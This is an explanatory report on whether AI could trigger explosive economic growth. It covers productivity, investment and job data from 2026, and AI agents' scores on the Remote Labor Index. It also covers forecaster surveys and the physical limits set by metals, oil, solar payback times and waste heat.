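In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; published in a journal in 2021), the economist William Nordhaus tried to identify signs that would appear before explosive growth. He reasoned that if computers were taking over production, productivity and wages would rise faster, equipment would get cheaper at an increasing rate, and more income would go to capital, meaning the owners of machines, buildings and software.

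Five of his seven tests were negative. The two positive ones were capital's rising share of income and information technology's rising share of the capital stock. He extended both trends in a straight line and found that growth of 20 per cent a year was about a century away or more. If the process was accelerating, that method would give far too late a date, because acceleration looks almost linear at first. His negative results are more informative, but they describe the economy before modern AI.

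The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise with 12 indicators for the United States. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
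| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software compared with research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity and in energy use; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

The strong ratings are less impressive than they sound because the lab compares recent values with 2010 levels. An old trend therefore counts as evidence if it just continues, and both strong indicators were rising long before companies had useful AI.

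Capital's share of spending on electronics is the closest in the list to a measure of self-replication. It is the share of each dollar that goes to capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. It would be 100 per cent if machines made electronics from the mine onwards with no human labour, but it has been flat or slightly falling.

### Productivity and investment in 2026

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A month before, Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) had reported the first estimate, so the revision alone was worth 1.3 percentage points. Longer periods are a better guide:

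| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity is growing faster than in the weak decade before the pandemic, but only about as fast as it has on average since the Second World War. AI may have contributed, though the period of faster growth began three years before ChatGPT was released. In manufacturing, where an industrial explosion would have to show up, output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent over the year and has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019.

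AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest data-centre operators plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026, which is more than 1 per cent of American GDP. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI earns back the cost, so a construction boom is evidence only of what investors expect from AI.

The boom could also end. The macroeconomists in the same survey thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession, though their most common forecast was that the recession would not start before 2029. 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says large banks expect American growth to slow from 2.6 per cent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 per cent in 2027 as growth in AI investment passes its peak. The economy can slow in this way even while total AI spending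 keeps rising, because GDP growth depends on how much investment increases from one year to the next.

### What AI can do and who has lost work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

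That is a very large rise in 13 months. The index measures whole jobs that somebody wanted done, so it is more relevant to the economy than an exam score. But almost six in ten results are still unsatisfactory to the client, and the index covers only work that a freelancer can do on a computer from written instructions.

Employment has changed more slowly. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies reduced white-collar employment mostly by not hiring, rather than by dismissing people.

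AI is a possible cause, but for most of that period agents could complete almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI could still have reduced hiring by helping existing staff do more, or because employers expected it to improve. Higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021–22 would also have reduced recruitment. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued.

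Call centres are a more direct test, since chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. Moving work abroad could explain the losses in rich countries, where the decline began, but not the fall in the world total, so automation is probably part of the cause. But the fall is less than 2 per cent a year, and the Philippine industry association says that its contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

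Studies of individual workers conflict too. One found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI (reviewed in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Danish researchers found a similar fall among young workers, but it was not linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Something else may therefore have reduced hiring in these occupations, at least in Denmark.

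### What economists and forecasters expect

The most detailed recent survey of growth forecasts, also by Karger and colleagues, is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, somewhat above the usual official forecasts of 1.7 to 2 per cent.

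The survey then asked them to suppose that AI advanced rapidly. By 2030 it would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability, and robots could help in any home or factory. Economists' median forecast rose only to 3.5 per cent, and experts as a whole expected around 4 per cent. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and attributed about half of the decline, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

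At 4 per cent growth an economy doubles in about 17 years, far more slowly than in Binder's model. But his robots do nearly all the industrial work, while the robots in the survey only have to be capable of assisting. Respondents could also assume that regulation and slow adoption would hold AI back. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long run came from differing beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Few of them will therefore change their minds just because AI models become more impressive.

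Economists' forecasts deserve weight because past predictions of a break in the growth trend have usually failed. But nobody has observed an economy like the one in the rapid scenario, and respondents' answers varied considerably more when they considered it. Some people have bet on a much larger effect. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether American output per person will rise at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The odds are about four to one against, which would imply a chance of around 20 per cent, though a private bet reflects the views of only two people.

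### Which observations separate the views

Most current figures fit several views, because even those who expect an explosion do not expect it to begin while people still do most of the work.

| Observation | If growth stays ordinary | If an explosion is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth near its post-war average | Fits | Fits until machines do nearly all the work |
| Flat productivity in manufacturing | Fits | Fits until robots can run factories |
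| Remote Labor Index up from 2.5% to 41.3% | Fits if adoption is slow | Fits well |
| Heavy investment in data centres | Fits, as in earlier booms | Fits |
| Flat capital share of spending on electronics | Fits | Must rise towards 100% |

The rise in the Remote Labor Index counts against one version of the ordinary-growth view, in which AI's abilities stay close to their present level for a decade. It is consistent with Narayanan's view that abilities will improve quickly while organisations change slowly.

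Those who think people will lose their place would predict weak hiring and a falling share of income for workers. The labour share of American business output was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been declining long before modern AI. Wages don't help distinguish between the views. They have risen in some occupations where young people's job prospects are worsening, which could be a reassuring sign that AI is simply making experienced workers more valuable, but Kulveit and colleagues also expect wages to rise for a while before they collapse.

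The views' predictions will differ more clearly if AI completes nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If productivity growth then stays around 2 per cent for several years, slow adoption and weak links would be the best explanation. An industrial explosion would probably appear first in the industries that make machinery, where output would grow much faster than employment, and only later in GDP.

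## What energy, materials and heat allow

An automated economy that doubled every year, as Binder calculates it could, would be eight times its present size after three years and more than a thousand times after ten. It would need metal, energy and somewhere to release its heat, and some of these would run short within a couple of doublings, while others would last much longer.

### Metals and their substitutes

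Machines and factories consist mostly of steel, and iron is plentiful. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that even in an economy ten times as large, iron mines would need at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne, because the poorest ores in use contain about half as much iron as the richest. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, and the main constraint on producing it is the electricity for smelting, about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne.

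Copper is a bigger problem. The average grade of copper ore, the share of metal in the rock, has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines with today's designs would therefore require mining about as much again, from poorer deposits. Halving the grade doubles the rock that a mine must dig and crush for each tonne of metal, and roughly doubles the equipment it needs.

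| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Rock per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

Mining is such a small part of the economy that these increases barely slow growth. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital per tonne, Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77, which lengthens the doubling time by about a week.

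The bottom row of the table is less reliable. Ten times today's stock would contain about 8 billion tonnes of copper, but geologists put the world's remaining resources at 5 to 6 billion, including undiscovered deposits. Mining ordinary rock would not easily make up the difference. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals occur in two very different forms. In ores they form separate mineral grains, which a mill can crush and sort. In common rock, single atoms of the metal replace other atoms inside silicate crystals, so freeing them requires breaking down the whole crystal chemically. For copper, the change comes at a grade of around 0.1 per cent, below which extraction takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

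An economy ten times the size of today's would have to use less copper per machine, which is feasible because aluminium can replace copper in most uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper.

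Some rarer elements are harder to replace. Strong magnets that work at high temperatures contain a little dysprosium, and a robot economy would need many of these magnets for its motors. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much unwanted material to get it. Ordinary ferrite magnets need no dysprosium but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that use them would be heavier. The extra weight would matter less in a factory than in a robot's hand.

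### Fuel and electricity

Oil would run short sooner than any of these metals. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building today's stock of machines, buildings and roads took about a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels. Quadrupling that stock would take about another 1,500 billion, which is why he says it would largely exhaust the reserves.

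That calculation leaves no oil for running the economy during the expansion. When fuel for transport and raw material for chemicals are included, each additional stock needs 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and the oil runs out when the economy is about two and a half to three times its present size. Binder's appendix puts the limit lower, at about twice the present size. On any of these figures, oil could support no more than two doublings with present methods.

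Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal much longer, but warming would limit the use of coal long before supplies ran out. On Binder's figures, building nine more stocks like today's would take roughly 1,200 billion tonnes of coal. Burning that would release about 2,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as people have emitted since 1850, and warm the planet by about another degree Celsius. Running the larger economy on coal would add much more.

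Electricity could replace most of this fuel, but power stations that don't burn anything need more capital. Binder recalculates the growth rate for an economy that runs entirely on one source of power, using projected costs for 2030. None of these figures allows for construction delays or consumption.

| Power source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
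| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas wells needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Batteries account for most of the slowdown in the solar case, and four hours of storage would not last through a night. Factories could shut down after dark instead, but then their machines would stand idle for half the day.

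Binder's main results understate this cost. He accounts for both poorer mines and cleaner power by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers the growth rate only to 0.70. His own figure for solar with batteries is far lower, at 0.45. The construction delays in his central case would reduce that to roughly 0.40, so the economy would double in about 1.7 years instead of 1.2. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, and cheaper solar panels and batteries would restore some of the lost growth.

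### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, according to *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, an article on the energy-industry website Energy Central. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight, around 240 watts per square metre averaged over day and night. This is why waste heat has so far affected the climate much less than greenhouse gases have.

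Exponential growth would soon change that. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to radiate 1 per cent more heat it needs to warm by only about a quarter of a per cent, or about 0.6°C, if nothing else changes. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. With these effects, each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the surface by about 0.75°C. The table assumes that energy use grows in step with output and that none of the extra energy comes from sunlight.

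| Doublings of energy use | Heat released | Per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.04 watts | 0.03°C |
| 3 | 160 TW | 0.3 watts | 0.2°C |
| 5 | 640 TW | 1.3 watts | 0.9°C |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 2.5 watts | 1.9°C |
| 7 | 2,560 TW | 5 watts | 3.8°C |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 10 watts | 7.5°C |

The warming would become noticeable after about five doublings. After six, waste heat would affect the climate about as much as all human activity has so far. The oceans take decades to warm, so an economy that doubled every year could go from the third row of the table to the last before more than a fraction of the resulting warming had occurred.

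According to Energy Central, if energy use kept growing at the present rate, roughly tenfold per century, in 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the surface would reach the boiling point of water. A rough check gives a similar temperature, because the planet would have to radiate about 2.7 times as much heat as now, which would raise the average surface temperature from 15°C to about 95°C.

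In a footnote to their research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar set the heat limit at the point where civilisation produces significantly more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun. Serious warming would begin about seven doublings of energy production earlier, so their limit is much too high if the aim is to keep the present climate.

Like ordinary nuclear power, fusion would be subject to this limit, although its fuel is abundant and it emits no carbon dioxide. A fusion plant that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would release 2.5 units of heat for every unit of electricity, including the heat from using that electricity.

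Solar power adds less heat than fusion because most of the sunlight a panel catches would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat depends on what the panel covers. Bright desert sand reflects about 35 per cent of sunlight, while a panel reflects perhaps 10 per cent and delivers 20 per cent as electricity. Covering the sand therefore adds 25 units of heat for every 20 units of electricity, a ratio of 1.25 to one, which is half that of fusion. The ratio is 0.5 to one on land that reflects 20 per cent, and close to zero over dark ocean. For the same warming, switching from fusion to solar would allow one more doubling of electricity output in a bright desert and more than two on darker land.

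Solar power needs space, however. A good panel in a sunny place delivers about 40 watts per square metre on average. Covering a tenth of the world's land, an area more than one and a half times that of the Sahara, would supply about 600 TW, or 30 times present energy use. Covering all the land would supply about 6,000 TW if every place were that sunny, but would leave no room for farms or forests. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher ceiling of about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures now. These panels would not supply that much even if they covered the oceans too, so the estimate requires much more efficient ones.

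### How quickly solar power can reproduce

The energy payback time of a solar panel is how long it takes to generate the energy that went into making it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the power went into making more panels, and everything else were free, the number of panels could grow by at most a tenth per day. In general

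maximum growth rate = 1 / payback time

and the shortest doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or about seven days in this example. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels start contributing before the old ones have paid for themselves.

Binder applies this rule in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4: Cheap Power*. Today's solar power stations take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as it takes to build them, including the energy used throughout their supply chain. Steelmakers and machine-tool makers, by contrast, can replace the steel or machine tools they themselves use within about a month. In an economy that ran on today's solar panels, electricity generation would therefore limit growth more than any other industry.

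Much of that energy goes into glass and metal that protect the panels for 25 years. In a fast-growing economy, panels, like other machines, could be flimsier, so Binder designs a system to last one year. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll and staple to the ground. Inside it are two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film would generate as much energy as it took to make in little more than a day. For the whole system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this would take 10.4 days.

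Factories take energy to build too, and fast growth makes this cost more important. For example, an aluminium smelting cell contains as much energy as it processes in 16 days. Spread over a working life of years, that is negligible, but if the economy doubles every two weeks, the average cell has been running for less than three weeks. Its construction then nearly doubles the energy cost of the aluminium it has made. Adding up such costs for every process gives

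payback time in days = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. Since g cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, the two conditions together give a maximum of 0.054 a day.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Panels, batteries and power line | 7 days |
| The factories that make them | 13 days |
| Delays in manufacturing and construction | 16 days |

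With factories like today's instead of Binder's lighter designs, the second figure would be 32 days. The doubling time would also stay at about a month or less if there were long waits at every step of the supply chain.

These are limits on how fast energy supply could grow, not forecasts for the economy. Binder thinks that mining and smelting could keep up, but is less sure about robots and chips, whose supply chains are much longer. The design also depends on parts that nobody has shown to work for long enough. One catalyst in its batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year. The AI model Claude helped design the system and estimated the size of the factories.

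Short-lived panels would also make recycling essential. A system of this kind supplying 1,000 TW would contain about 880 million tonnes of copper. If builders replaced it every year and lost 5 per cent of the copper each time, they would need 44 million tonnes of new copper a year, nearly twice what the world mines now. At around 100 TW, the perovskite would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, although seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other designs might not need caesium.

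### What living things suggest

Some bacteria and algae double within hours, so complicated machinery can copy itself quickly. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* lists genome size and the time needed to build ribosomes, the large structures that make proteins, among the limits on how fast cells can divide. A bacterial ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids and can add about 20 a second to a growing protein, so it needs at least six minutes to produce the protein for another ribosome, which resembles a payback time.

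Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains for comparison, because bacteria cannot do complex work such as building a power station. Two fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days, doubling in little more than a day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, double in about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar base their limit of days or weeks on these doubling times.

The comparison shows that such speeds are physically possible. It is much weaker evidence about industry, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made. A robot factory has to start from rock, and separating metals from rock takes a lot of energy. Flies also only need to make more flies, whereas the machines in an industrial explosion would have to produce everything from bearings to chips.

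Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how far practice could speed up robot production. If robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each ran on 100 watts like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots made by the time they wrote, which was under 100,000. They assume that the doubling time starts at a year and falls tenfold for every 10-fold to 100,000-fold increase in production.

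| Tenfold increases needed to cut the doubling time tenfold | Final doubling time |
|---|---|
| 5 | a few days |
| 3 | a few hours |
| 1 | less than a second |

The bottom row is impossible, so the learning curve must stop holding before that point. A bigger problem is the starting point. Humanoid robots can increase a billionfold because there are so few of them, but the mines, mills and power stations that supply them already exist on a large scale. Robots using 5 per cent of sunlight would consume about 500 times as much energy as people do now, an increase of only nine doublings. If those industries' costs halved with every three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, their doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks.

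Nanotechnology is the route to the highest copying speeds because small machines have more surface for their weight and can take in material faster. But if they run on sunlight, they are still limited by how much falls on each square metre. Binder's film takes about 4 megajoules per square metre to make and collects that much energy in just over a day. If each square metre also had to supply the energy to make a kilogram of other machinery, and that machinery took as much energy per kilogram as the film, collecting the energy for both would take 13 days, however small the machines were.

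Binder similarly concludes that nanotechnology would still need weeks to double if it stored power overnight and sent it across a country, because batteries and cables face the same physical limits at any scale. He cannot rule out doubling in several days if it did all its work where it collected its energy. The energy such machines would need is unknown, and engineers might also have to protect them from weather, dirt and each other's waste heat.

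### How many doublings the Earth allows

Growth on Earth would soon reach physical limits, so its speed matters less than it seems. The table shows doublings of energy use from today's 20 TW.

| Limit | Increase | Doublings | Time at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil runs out with present methods | up to 4 times | up to 2 | up to 46 years |
| Solar panels cover a tenth of the land | 30 times | 5 | 113 years |
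| Heat from nuclear power or fusion matches people's effect on the climate so far | 64 times | 6 | 139 years |
| Solar panels cover all the land | 300 times | 8 | 190 years |
| Forethought's ceiling for solar power on Earth | 3,000 times | 12 | 267 years |

How soon an economy would reach these limits depends on how fast it doubles. Keeping most of the world's land for other uses would mean stopping growth after about five or six doublings. After a slow start while industry retools, that would take five or six years if the economy doubled every year, or five or six months if it doubled every month.

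*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) considers AI raising growth in electricity alone from 3 to 15 per cent a year, at which rate solar panels would cover all the land in 38 years instead of 190. The paper's abstract describes AI as turning millennia into decades, but a growth rate five times as high would only cut the wait to a fifth.

The small number of doublings also makes very fast growth less likely. At the pace of learning assumed earlier for robots, the eighth doubling would come after five years and would still take three months. Practice alone could not bring doubling times down to days before the land ran out. Research might do so sooner, but doubling every week would use up all eight doublings in two months.

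The number of possible doublings could be somewhat higher, because output can grow without using more energy. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, and every halving of the energy needed per unit of output allows one more doubling. But the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that physics allows, so improving them could provide at most one more doubling. Larger gains would have to come from making products that need less metal, or from collecting sunlight beyond the Earth.
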